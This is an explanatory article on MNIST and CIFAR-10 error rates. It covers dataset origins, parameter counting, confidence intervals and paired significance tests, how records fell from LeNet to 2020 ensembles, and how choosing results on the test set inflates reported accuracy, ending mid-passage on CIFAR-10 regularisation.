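# MNIST and CIFAR-10 error rates: how close small convolutional networks come to the record, and what the gap means for interpretability research

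## What the two benchmarks measure and how to read an error rate

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are collections of small labelled images that researchers use to compare image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. MNIST, from 1994, contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, from 2009, contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set of other images, on which it is scored. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), machine learning researchers made a habit of using fixed datasets as benchmarks only in the 1980s.

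The best published classifiers mislabel about one MNIST test digit in a thousand and about one CIFAR-10 test photograph in two hundred, which leaves little room for improvement on either benchmark. Researchers still use both as convenient test material, notably in interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes. They often try a new method first on a small network, one with fewer than about a million adjustable numbers, because it trains quickly and has few enough parts to inspect. Such a network makes more mistakes than the record-holder, the classifier with the lowest published error. How much this matters to someone who only wants a network to explain depends on the images and, to a surprising degree, on how the gap in error is calculated.

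### The digits

The MNIST digits come from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected around 1990, when the Census Bureau wanted to know whether machines could read handwriting. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992), in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, report that 2,100 of 3,400 permanent Census field workers sent back a form and 500 high-school students filled one in during class. The students' digits were harder to read. Field workers who bothered to return a form were probably trying harder. The software that cut forms into single characters also failed more often on the field workers' forms, perhaps on the messiest writing, which would then never have reached the dataset.

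NIST had meant the tidy digits, written by census staff, for training and the untidy ones, written by students, for testing. That makes a poor experiment, since a classifier can fail merely because the two groups write differently. Students cross their sevens far more often, for instance, and when Kodak's team added crossed sevens to its training digits, its error on the students' writing fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. The makers of MNIST therefore mixed the two sources. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) explains that they put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, then filled the rest of each set with census workers' digits. The result has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, 0 to 9.

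MNIST's makers shrank every digit to fit a 20×20 pixel box, which turned the black-and-white scans grey at the edges, and centred it by its centre of mass in a 28×28 field. A classifier therefore receives digits of the same size, in the same place, on a blank background. In *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend the set to people who want to try methods on real data without spending much effort preparing it.

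*Machine-assisted human classification of segmented characters for OCR testing and training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1993) describes the system NIST built to label the students' characters. A program did part of the recognising, and a person checked every classification. NIST also lists hand-checked classifications for its whole collection of more than 800,000 characters. When one person classified the first 10,000 of the students' digits without seeing the labels, at about two a second, 1.57% of the answers were wrong. That person was working quickly and saw only digits from the harder source, so the 1.57% is not a fair measure of human performance to compare with MNIST scores.

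Most errors on the MNIST test set come from the digits written by students. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST digits to their writers and found that the test set consists of 5,001 students' digits followed by 4,999 digits from just 48 census employees. The employees' digits are so clean that they add little to any classifier's error. A classifier that gets 1% of the test set wrong therefore gets close to 2% of the students' digits wrong and almost none of the employees'.

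### The photographs

A CIFAR-10 image is 32×32 pixels in colour, so it consists of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value per pixel), compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. No image belongs to two classes, and the dataset excludes pickup trucks, which might have fit two.

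The CIFAR-10 images come from a larger collection of 80 million. Groups at MIT and New York University had searched the web for every non-abstract English noun in the lexical database WordNet and reduced the resulting images to 32×32 pixels. The search words served as labels but were very unreliable, so Krizhevsky paid students by the hour to filter the images (*Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, 2009). Each student took one class, looked through the images found with the class name or a narrower term, such as "frigate" for ship, and removed those that did not belong. An image had to be photo-realistic and show one prominent instance of the object, which could be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle as long as the student could still identify it. Krizhevsky's team then checked every label.

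The student labeling a CIFAR-10 image already had a word for it, such as "cat", and only had to confirm that it fit, rather than choose among ten classes. For most images this makes no difference. For a brown smudge that might be a cat or a dog, the label may depend more on the original search than on the 1,024 pixels.

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST because its photographs vary in viewpoint, lighting, background and animal breed, while MNIST's digits vary in their strokes. Even Krizhevsky's first classifiers seldom mistook animals for vehicles, but they often confused cats with dogs.

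### Test error and network size

Test error is the percentage of test images for which a classifier's label differs from the official one, and accuracy is 100% minus test error. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so each misclassified image adds 0.01 percentage points to the test error, and the results of two single runs can differ only by multiples of that amount. LeCun's 1998 paper prints all 82 test digits that one version of its network LeNet-5 got wrong, a test error of 0.82%.

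The error rate counts every mistake equally. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking it for a truck, and a near miss counts the same as a confident mistake. Where the official label is wrong, the right answer counts as an error.

Comparisons of error rates also involve the size of the network, measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network computes its answer in layers of simple units. In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

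A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights than a fully connected layer because it slides a few small grids of weights, called filters, over the whole image. With a 5×5 filter, the layer multiplies each of the 25 weights by the pixel underneath, sums the products, adds the bias, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and writes the result into a new grid called the feature map. It then moves the filter one pixel and repeats. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces a high value wherever the image goes from bright to dark from left to right, so the network does not have to learn to detect that edge separately at each position.

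On a grey image, a 5×5 filter has 25 weights and one bias, or 26 parameters. The first layer of LeNet-5 has six such filters, so it has 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. LeCun gave the network digits with a blank border, 32×32 pixels in all, so each filter has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. The layer reuses its 156 parameters at every position, which makes 784 × 156 = 122,304 connections. In a fully connected layer with the same 4,704 outputs, each output would need 1,024 weights, one per pixel, and a bias, for a total of about 4.8 million parameters.

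For any convolutional layer in which every filter reads all the input channels, the rule is:

parameters = number of filters × (filter height × filter width × input channels + 1)

The number of parameters in a convolutional layer depends on the number of input channels but not on the size of the image. On a colour image each 5×5 filter needs 75 weights instead of 25, so the same six filters have 456 parameters, including one bias each. In deeper layers the channels are the feature maps of the previous layer, so sixteen 5×5 filters that each take six maps as input have 16 × 151 = 2,416 parameters. LeNet-5 uses fewer because most of these filters take only three or four of the maps. Between its convolutions, LeNet-5 also averages neighbouring cells of each map, which shrinks the maps and makes the exact position of a feature matter less.

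Most of a convolutional network's parameters usually come after the filters. LeNet-5 has 60,000 trainable parameters, and 48,120 of them are in one late layer, in effect fully connected, that links the last small maps to 120 units. Two networks with identical filters can therefore differ in size by a factor of several because of their later layers.

### Three ways to state a gap

In a hypothetical example, a small network makes 100 mistakes on one of these test sets, a test error of 1.0%, and the record-holder makes 10, or 0.1%. We can compare them by subtracting the errors, dividing them, or calculating what fraction of the record-holder's improvement over random guessing the small network achieves. Random guessing among ten classes gives an accuracy of 10%, so this last measure is (accuracy − 10) divided by (record accuracy − 10).

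| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1.0 − 0.1 | 0.9 percentage points |
| Error ratio | 1.0 ÷ 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy | (99.0 − 10) ÷ (99.9 − 10) | 99.0% |

The small network's error rate is ten times the best model's, but its accuracy above chance is 99% as high. A reader who sees only one of these figures will get the wrong idea of the other.

Which measure is better depends on the use. A bank that reads cheques by machine cares about the number of mistakes, and ten times as many would be a disaster. For a researcher who wants a network that has learned to tell digits apart, the share seems more relevant, but it is high for almost any classifier because most of the improvement over chance is easy. The share equals 1 − difference / (90 − record error), so when the record is near zero, each percentage point of difference lowers it by only about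 a ninetieth. LeCun reports a 12% error on MNIST for a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels. Against a record of 0.1%, its share is still 87%.

The error ratio has the opposite weakness, because a few images can change it a lot when the record error rate is close to zero. If the record-holder in the example had made 5 mistakes instead of 10, the ratio would have doubled to 20, even though the small network's error rate stayed the same.

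### How much of an error rate is luck

A test set is a sample. Another 10,000 digits from the same kinds of writers would have given the same classifier a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of how different is the confidence interval

ν ± z√(ν(1−ν)/n)

where ν is the observed error rate, n the number of test images, and z a constant that depends on how sure one wants to be. For 95% confidence z is about 2. Intervals built this way should contain the classifier's long-run error rate about 95 times in 100.

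For an error of 1% on 10,000 images, the square root comes to 0.001, and doubling it gives ±0.2 percentage points. The long-run rate plausibly lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, or 80 to 120 mistakes. LeCun quotes an uncertainty of about 0.1% for the results of 1998, which matches z = 1 at this level. For an error of 0.09%, or nine images, the interval is ±0.06 points, from 0.03% to 0.15%. This interval is narrower in points but much wider in proportion, running from 3 mistakes to 15. An error rate of 1% is about 11 times the record of 0.09%, but the record's uncertainty alone stretches that ratio from about 7 to about 33.

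The formula is less reliable at error counts this low because it uses an approximation that needs a fair number of errors to work. For nine errors, an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 4 to 17, which is a little higher and wider than the formula's range. For a classifier with no errors, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width.

The formula leaves out two other sources of luck. Training starts from random numbers, so the same network trained twice will usually make a slightly different number of mistakes, and the best of several runs is partly lucky. The formula also assumes that a researcher uses the test set only once. If researchers test many models on it, some will score well by chance. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk that an interval misses the true error rate by the number of trials, which widens every interval. Yadav and Bottou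 calculate that an error rate of 2% has an interval of ±0.5 points after 50 experiments, compared with about ±0.3 after one.

### Two classifiers on the same images

Comparing two classifiers is easier than measuring the error rate of either one, provided both are tested on the same images. If the test set happens to contain many badly written fours, both error rates rise, but the difference between them changes little. That difference depends only on the images that exactly one of the two classifies correctly.

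Call n₁₂ the number of images that the first classifier gets wrong and the second gets right, and n₂₁ the number for which it is the other way round. If the two were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the gap between heads and tails in m tosses is typically about √m. So the first classifier counts as worse, with 95% confidence, when

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

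Yadav and Bottou work through a realistic case in which one classifier makes 200 mistakes and a second makes 170. Their separate intervals are roughly 1.7% to 2.3% and 1.4% to 2.0%. Suppose that 160 of the mistakes are common to both, so that 40 belong to the first classifier alone and 10 to the second alone. The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 1.7 × √50, about 12, so the first classifier is clearly worse even though the intervals overlap.

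The margin is wide enough that, with the same correction for repeated use, the result of the comparison holds even if it is one of 4,545 made on that test set. The absolute error rate of 2%, however, could no longer be distinguished from 1.7% after 50 experiments. A ranking can therefore remain reliable even when the error rates behind it have become imprecise. Later tests on fresh images, recovered for MNIST and newly collected for CIFAR-10, supported this.

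The paired test needs at least five additional mistakes in 10,000 to declare one classifier worse with 95% confidence, although Yadav and Bottou remark that four are enough. Four fair coins all land heads one time in sixteen, which is more than 5%. Even five are enough only if there are no disagreements in the other direction. If the disagreements split 52 to 48, the difference is four images but the threshold is 17, so the test finds no significant difference.

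The comparison also needs the list of mistakes, and most papers print only a total. A reader with two totals can still work out the worst case, in which the classifiers have no mistakes in common and every error counts as a disagreement. With 200 and 170 mistakes, the threshold then rises to about 33, so a difference of 30 falls just short. For the invented small network and record-holder, with 100 and 10 mistakes, the threshold is about 18 and the difference is 90, so that gap is real however many mistakes they share. For two models near the record, with 15 and 10 mistakes, the result depends on the overlap. The difference of five just passes if the better model's 10 mistakes are all among the other's 15, but falls far short if they share none.

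## MNIST from 1994 to 2020: from small networks that held the record to ensembles near zero error

In 1995 the lowest published test error on MNIST was 0.7%, from three small convolutional networks with about 51,000 parameters in total. By 2020 it was 0.09%, from nine networks with nearly 14 million. The number of misclassified test images fell from 70 to 9. Larger networks account for only part of this improvement. Training on altered images and combining networks by vote contributed at least as much, and the improvement on the last few images depends on researchers having seen test scores before choosing which networks to combine.

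### The LeNet series

MNIST came out of AT&T Bell Laboratories, which already had a family of digit classifiers to test on it. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) reports test errors for eleven of them, six of which show how error varied with size.

| Classifier | Parameters | Test error | Mistakes (rounded) | Distorted training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
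| Linear | 4,010 | 8.4% | 840 | no |
| LeNet-1 | about 3,000 | 1.7% | 170 | no |
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units | about 123,300 | 1.6% | 160 | no |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% | 110 | no |
| LeNet-5 | about 60,000 | 0.9% | 90 | yes |
| Three boosted LeNet-4s | about 51,000 | 0.7% | 70 | yes |

The linear classifier has one weight for each of 400 pixels and each of ten digits, plus ten biases. Both it and the fully connected network had some help, because the team straightened slanted digits before passing them on. (LeCun's 12% for a linear classifier refers to digits with their natural slant.)

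LeNet-1 made only about ten more mistakes than the fully connected network, with one fortieth of the parameters. It needs about 100,000 multiply-and-add steps to classify a digit, close to the fully connected network's 123,000. But it uses each parameter about 33 times, at different positions in the image, while the fully connected network uses each weight once. Because its filters slide over the whole image, LeNet-1 learns to detect a horizontal stroke once, while the fully connected network has to learn this separately at each height.

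Weight sharing therefore builds the designers' knowledge about images into the network. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt showed that a fully connected network lacks this knowledge. If the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same fixed way and the network is retrained, its results will be identical, because it never had any information about which pixels were neighbours. A convolutional network would lose most of its advantage on such images, since its filters rely on adjacent pixels being related.

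LeCun and colleagues were more puzzled by the fully connected network's success than by LeNet-1's. The fully connected network had twice as many weights as there were training images, so in principle it could have fit the training set and still failed on new digits. They conjectured that training protects against this because the weights start small, which makes the network behave almost like a linear classifier, and its effective capacity grows only as the weights grow.

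The boosted networks made the fewest mistakes. The team trained one LeNet-4 in the usual way, a second on a set of digits half of which the first had got wrong, and a third on digits on which the first two disagreed. They classified each test digit by adding up the three networks' scores. A network with a 1% error rate gets too few of the 60,000 training digits wrong to train the next network, so the team generated as many new digits as it needed by shifting, rotating, scaling and skewing the real ones and varying the thickness of their lines.

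Boosting helped even more when the classifier could reject some digits. To reach 0.5% error on the remaining digits, LeNet-1 had to reject 3.7% of the test set, LeNet-4 had to reject 1.8%, and the boosted ensemble of three networks had to reject only 0.5%.

### How error fell with size

LeNet-1 and LeNet-4 both learned from undistorted digits, so they give a rough estimate of what size alone was worth. If error is proportional to some power b of the parameter count, then

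b = ln(1.1 / 1.7) / ln(17,000 / 3,000) ≈ −0.435 / 1.735 ≈ −0.25

At this slope, doubling the number of parameters removes about 16% of the mistakes, and halving the mistakes takes 16 times as many parameters.

A trend based on two points is weak evidence. LeCun and colleagues quote an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points on each error rate, which by itself allows any slope from about −0.17 to −0.34. Size is also not the only difference between the networks, since LeNet-4 has an extra layer and uses digits of 20×20 pixels instead of LeNet-1's 16×16.

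LeNet-5 had both more parameters than LeNet-4 and distorted training images, so it can't serve as a third point for measuring the effect of parameters alone. The team measured an error rate of 0.9%, close to the 0.8% that the line predicts for 60,000 parameters. But if the distortions removed some of the mistakes, as they did in every later experiment that tested them on their own, the additional parameters removed fewer than the line suggests.

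### Bent digits

Simard and colleagues at Microsoft did separate the two. Earlier teams had mostly used affine distortions, such as shifts, rotations and skews, which keep straight lines straight. Simard's team bent the digits by giving every pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement, blurring the displacements over about four pixels so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and multiplying them by a strength setting. Too little blurring turns the digit into noise, and too much only shifts it. A moderate amount makes the strokes wobble, roughly as if a less steady hand had written them.

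The team trained the same networks on different versions of the digits. The mistakes, from error rates rounded to a tenth of a percent, were:

| Network | Undistorted | Affine | Elastic (bent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units | 160 | 110 | 70 |
| Convolutional | not reported | 60 | 40 |

The fully connected network made less than half as many errors as before, with the same number of parameters. It has over 600,000 parameters. The convolutional network beat it on both kinds of distorted digit with about a fifth as many. That count is 132,540, calculated from the layer sizes: five 5×5 filters, fifty more that each read all five maps, 100 hidden units and ten outputs.

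This small network made 40 mistakes and held the record outright. Going by the LeNet slope, a network of its size would have made about 66. Reducing the second layer from 50 filters to 25 made the results worse, but increasing it to 100 did not improve them.

Simard's team also reached 0.4% without tuning on the test set. It chose its settings by the error on 10,000 held-back training digits and only then used the test set. Many later records do not meet this standard.

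### Four systems, different mistakes

By 2006 several quite different methods had error rates close to Simard's. In *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, Keysers (2006) compared the lists of mistakes from four of them image by image.

Simard's network made 42 mistakes. A method that compares digits pixel by pixel made 54. It matches each pixel of a test digit to the best fit near the same place in a stored digit, then classifies the test digit by the three most similar stored digits. A support vector machine, which draws the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples, made 56 after training on shifted copies of those examples. A method that matches points along the outlines of digits made 63.

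The four systems made similar numbers of mistakes, but often on different images. Their lists contain 215 mistakes on 127 different images, and only eight images appear on all four lists. At least one other system correctly classified most of the images that any one system got wrong.

Keysers then calculated how the four systems would have done if they had voted, with Simard's network breaking ties. They would have made 35 mistakes, an error rate of 0.35%. The combination is hypothetical because for two of the systems Keysers knew which images were misclassified but not which wrong labels they were given. He therefore had to assume that all wrong answers to an image agreed, so a real combination could only have done as well or better.

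Keysers used bootstrapping to check whether these gaps were luck. He drew many test sets from the 10,000 images, allowing repeats, and counted how often one system beat another. The combination beat Simard's network in 94% of the sets, just short of the usual 95% threshold. Simard's network beat the support vector machine in 96% and the pixel-matching method in 92%.

The paired test that Yadav and Bottou recommend leads to the same conclusions. The support vector machine missed 36 digits that Simard's network got right, and the network missed 22 that the support vector machine got right. The difference of 14 just exceeds the threshold of 13. For the pixel-matching method, the counts are 37 and 25, and the difference of 12 falls just short of the threshold. At this level of error, a lead of a dozen images is at the limit of what MNIST can establish, even with a complete list of each method's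 mistakes.

Keysers also warned that MNIST has no separate set for choosing between versions of a method, which tempts researchers to try many versions on the test set and report the best. The pixel-matching method was an exception, because its developers chose all its settings on a smaller collection of postal digits and then ran it on MNIST once.

### Large networks and committees

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) set the next record in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They went back to fully connected networks, without any weight sharing, and made them very large. Graphics processors made this practical by speeding up training about 40 times, though the largest network still took 114.5 hours.

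| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Mistakes | Fewest at any stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 49 | 44 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 46 | 40 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 41 | 39 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 35 | 32 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 44 | 43 |

From the smallest network to the largest, error fell roughly as size to the power −0.15, a slower decline with size than between the two LeNets. Shape also mattered, since the nine-layer network had a higher error rate than a four-layer one with fewer weights.

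The team trained all five networks on digits with new affine and elastic distortions for every pass through the training set. Each network therefore seldom received the same image twice, which is how Cireşan and colleagues explain why 12 million weights did not simply memorise 60,000 digits. Sheer size could replace built-in knowledge of images, but their largest network only just beat Simard's, even with about 90 times as many parameters and seven more years of computing progress behind it.

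The last two columns of the table show how much a researcher gains by using the test set to choose when to stop training, an effect that is rarely measured. Cireşan's team made that choice using the error on undistorted training digits, which gives the official number of mistakes. The last column shows how many mistakes the same networks would have made if the team had stopped at the best test result. Every network would have made between one and six fewer. A difference of six is small for a network that makes 160 mistakes, but large when the record is below 20.

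A year later, the same group combined seven such networks in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). To make the networks' mistakes differ, they stretched or squeezed the training digits to six different widths, from 10 to 20 pixels. They trained one network on each version and a seventh on the original digits, then averaged the seven outputs. The individual networks made between 35 and 52 mistakes each, and the committee made 31.

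In the group's preliminary experiments with small fully connected networks, using different widths reduced the committee's errors. Seven networks that differed only in their random starting weights made 172 to 191 mistakes each on undistorted digits, and their committee made 170, hardly an improvement. With the different widths, the members made 137 to 179 mistakes and the committee made 131. When the team also distorted the digits during training, the members made 59 to 78 and the committee made 43. A committee corrects a mistake only if enough members get that image right, so combining networks that all fail on the same digits doesn't help.

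After this, committees of networks held the record. A group of 35 convolutional networks lowered it to 23 mistakes in 2012. A year later, DropConnect lowered it to 21. This training method switches off a random selection of weights at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (Byerly, Kalganova and Dear, 2020) lists the next record as 18 mistakes, set in 2018 by a vote of 30 networks with randomly generated designs.

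Five years of work thus reduced the number of misclassified test images by three. Most other new methods had error rates slightly above the record. Papers With Code 2, an archive of benchmark results, lists seven from 2015 to 2020 with error rates between 0.23% and 0.29%. The best and worst of these differ by only six misclassified images, so their order means little.

### The ensembles of 2020

Two teams reported lower errors in 2020, both with votes among fairly small convolutional networks. Both also made heavy use of the test set.

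Byerly and colleagues built a network of nine convolutional layers that adds up predictions made after the third, sixth and ninth layers. It uses capsules, groups of numbers handled as a unit, in place of the usual fully connected layer. It has 1,514,187 parameters, according to Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on MNIST*. During training the team rotated, shifted and narrowed the digits and erased small patches of them.

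The team trained 96 copies of its preferred design, 32 for each of three ways of combining the predictions. The copies averaged about 23 mistakes, and the best made 17, a record for a single network. Each score is the copy's best on the test set over 300 passes through the training data, so the scores benefit from the kind of selection on test results that Cireşan's table measures.

Byerly and colleagues tried every possible combination of the 32 copies in each group as a voting ensemble, about 4.3 billion combinations per group. The best combinations, 248 across all three groups, made 13 mistakes each, a test error of 0.13%. Anyone choosing a combination without seeing the test labels would have had practically no chance of finding one this good.

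The study is more informative about which digits are hard. All 96 copies agreed on 9,912 test images. Every copy misclassified the same five images, three of which are among the eight that all four of Keysers's systems got wrong in 2006. Three of those four systems had also misclassified each of the other two. Fourteen years of new methods had solved many of the old failures, but a few remained.

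An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, used plainer networks, each with a stack of convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained 30 networks with filters of 3×3 pixels, 30 with 5×5 and 30 with 7×7. The layer sizes imply about 1.1 million parameters for each 3×3 or 5×5 network and about 2.3 million for each 7×7 network.

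Their famous 0.09% is the best result of the last of four set-ups:

| Set-up | Parameters (millions) | Average mistakes | Fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, 3×3 filters | 1.1 | 31 | 18 |
| Vote of three, one of each type | 4.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Two-level vote of nine, random members | 13.6 | 19 | 11 |
| Two-level vote of nine, selected members | 13.6 | 14 | 9 |

The two-level vote uses nine networks in three groups, each made up of three networks of the same type. Each group votes on an answer, and a second vote among the three answers decides the result. Using three networks instead of one removes about a third of the mistakes, and using nine instead of three removes about one more mistake.

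An and colleagues used the test set in three ways to reach the two-level record. They kept the version of each network that had the highest test accuracy during training. For the last row, they combined only the ten trios of each type that did best on the test set. They then reported the best of these combinations, which made 9 errors, while the average was 14.

The first of these choices, when to stop, reduced the count by about eight mistakes. A network with 5×5 filters averaged about 32 mistakes over the later part of training, but the versions that the team kept made 24. The difference is nearly as large as the total number of mistakes in the record result.

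In *Matuzas' Deep Network*, the programmer aabbtree77 objects that nobody could have picked the record combination from the training data, and estimates the practical error rate of An's method at 0.19% or 0.20%. That estimate seems right, if anything slightly low, because even the ensembles with randomly chosen members used versions of the networks that the team had saved because of their test scores. Some combination of these networks can match the official labels on 9,991 of the 10,000 test digits, but that is poor evidence that the same combination would make only nine mistakes on another 10,000.

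A third ensemble from the same year looks less selective. The code in Matuzas77's repository, *MNIST Ensemble Classifier*, trains 20 copies of one network from different random starting points and combines all of them. The copies make between 19 and 31 mistakes each, and the ensemble makes about 16. To save time, aabbtree77 reran the method with only three copies and got 18 mistakes. For someone following a recipe in 2020, 16 to 20 mistakes is a better estimate than 9 of how low an error they could expect to get.

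### Small networks beside the record

Each network in Matuzas77's ensemble has about 1.2 million parameters, slightly too many to count as small here. The best evidence on smaller networks comes from *Let's Keep It Simple* (Hasanpour, Rouhani and colleagues, 2016). Its SimpleNet is an ordinary 13-layer convolutional network with mostly 3×3 filters, trained on MNIST without distorted images. The full version, with about 5.5 million parameters, made 25 mistakes. A smaller version with 300,000 parameters made 28, an accuracy of 99.72%.

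Cutting the network to one eighteenth of its size therefore added three mistakes, too few to show that the larger version is better. The record at the time was 21 mistakes, set by the DropConnect ensemble. Even this gap of seven is significant in the paired test only if the two classifiers share at least 17 mistakes.

To test their design, Byerly and colleagues also trained a small, plain version of their network. It had the same nine convolutional layers but made a single prediction and used an ordinary fully connected layer. Based on its layer sizes, it had roughly 920,000 parameters. It made 31 mistakes on average.

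| Year | Small network | Parameters | Mistakes | Record at the time | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | LeNet-4 | 17,000 | 110 | 70 | 1.6 |
| 2003 | Simard's convolutional network | 132,540 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2016 | Slimmed SimpleNet | 300,000 | 28 | 21 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | Plain nine-layer network | about 920,000 | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |

The jump in the last row's ratio comes almost entirely from using the selected result of 9 mistakes as the record, so it doesn't show that small networks suddenly fell behind. Against the 19 mistakes of An's vote with random members, the ratio is again 1.6. A small network misclassified 40 more images than the record in 1995 and 22 more in 2020, or about 12 more with the fairer comparison.

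Small networks also improved far more than their growth in size would explain. If errors had kept falling with size at the rate seen between LeNet-1 and LeNet-4, a network would need about 4 million parameters to get down to 28 mistakes. The slimmed SimpleNet did it with 300,000. Better training explains the difference. An and colleagues measured the effect of two training methods that each add at most a handful of parameters. Their network with 5×5 filters made 24 mistakes with both methods, 32 without shifted and rotated training digits, and 37 without batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through each layer to a standard range during training.

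*Generalized Capsule Networks with Trainable Routing Procedure* (2018) includes an example of the opposite case, a large network without an especially good recipe. Its baseline, a conventional network with 35.4 million parameters, has a test error of 0.83%. That is 83 mistakes, one more than LeCun's LeNet-5 made in 1998 with 60,000 parameters.

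## CIFAR-10 from 2009 to 2021: what brought the record from 21% to 0.5%

In August 2010, a year after the dataset appeared, the lowest published test error on CIFAR-10 was 21.1%, or 2,110 of the 10,000 test photographs. By October 2020 it was 0.5%, or 50 photographs. Larger networks explain only part of this drop. Three networks that set records using CIFAR-10 images alone, in 2016, 2017 and 2019, each had about 26 million parameters, but the last made fewer than half as many errors as the first, mostly because of better training. The last large drop came from using outside data. The overall record-holders from late 2018 onwards were trained on at least a million other photographs before being trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000.

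### Fifty thousand photographs are easy to memorise

Krizhevsky set the 2010 record with a convolutional deep belief network, whose layers first learn to model images without labels. For that stage, Krizhevsky used 1.6 million pictures from the web collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from, so even this early record used data from outside CIFAR-10.

The next record-holders were trained only on CIFAR-10, and their main problem was overfitting, meaning they did much better on the training images than on new ones. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports a network with 0.0% error on the training images and 19.40% on the test images. That network used max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the highest value in each small block. Choosing the value at random instead, with higher values more likely, lowered the test error to about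 15.1%.

Researchers call such methods regularisation. They make memorising harder, usually by adding noise during training. The most influential was dropout, which works like DropConnect but randomly switches off whole units instead of single weights. At test time all units are on, with their weights scaled down to compensate. In *Network In Network* (2013), dropout cut one network's error from 14.51% to 10.41%.

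*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced a unit designed to go with dropout. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so its nonlinear function is learned in training rather than fixed in advance. The team's network had an error of 11.68% when trained on unaltered images and 9.38% when they added shifted and mirrored copies. By the end of the year, *Network In Network* had reached 8.81% with the same kinds of copies.

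More training data also lowered the error. Goodfellow and colleagues chose their settings on a held-back part of the training set, then retrained on all of it. Without that retraining, the error on unaltered images would have been 13.2% instead of 11.68%, or about 150 more mistakes.

### Deeper and wider networks

Ordinary max pooling halves the width and height of a feature map, so five rounds reduce a 32×32 image to a single cell. In *Fractional Max-Pooling*, Graham (2014) shrank the maps by a factor of only about 1.26 at a time, the cube root of 2, which allowed twelve rounds with a convolutional layer before each. The method approximates this factor by mixing steps of one and two cells, and it changes the mix on every pass, so the trained network may classify the same photograph differently each time. Graham combined the passes by voting, which reduced the number of mistakes from 450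 with one pass per image to 367 with twelve and 347 with a hundred. Going by its layer sizes, the network has nearly 80 million parameters, although *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) gives a figure of around 50 million.

Residual networks made much greater depth practical. Very deep plain networks are hard to train, partly because the signal that adjusts the weights can fade on its way back through the layers. A residual block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

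x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)

Here x_l is the set of feature maps entering block l, W_l is the block's weights, and F is usually two convolutional layers. If a block isn't needed, it can learn an F close to zero, so that the maps pass through nearly unchanged. This allowed researchers to stack hundreds of layers, but more depth did not always help. A residual network with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters had an error of 6.43%, while one with 1,202 layers and 10.2 million parameters had an error of 7.93%.

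Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, made the layers wider instead. The original design has three groups of blocks, with 16, 32 and 64 filters per layer. They multiplied these numbers by ten and used only 28 layers. Making a layer ten times as wide gives it about a hundred times as many weights. A 3×3 layer that turns 16 maps into 16 has 2,304 weights, and one that turns 160 into 160 has 230,400. But graphics processors handle a few wide layers much more efficiently than a thousand thin ones. The wide network had 36.5 million parameters and an error of 4.00%, against 4.92% for a thin network of 1,001 layers trained with the same batch size, and it ran 1.6 times as fast.

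*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its block, side by side, and adds a few new ones. If every layer adds 12, the tenth layer receives the block's input maps plus 9 × 12 = 108 others. Layers don't have to recompute earlier maps, so each can be narrow. The most accurate version, with 190 layers and 25.6 million parameters, had an error of 3.46%, and a version with only 0.8 million parameters had an error of 4.51%.

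### The same networks, trained better

By 2017 the networks had more than enough capacity for 50,000 images, and regularisation became the main source of progress again. Gastaldi (2017), in *Shake-Shake regularization*, took a residual network with two parallel branches in each block and mixed them at random:

x_{i+1} = x_i + α F₁(x_i) + (1 − α) F₂(x_i)

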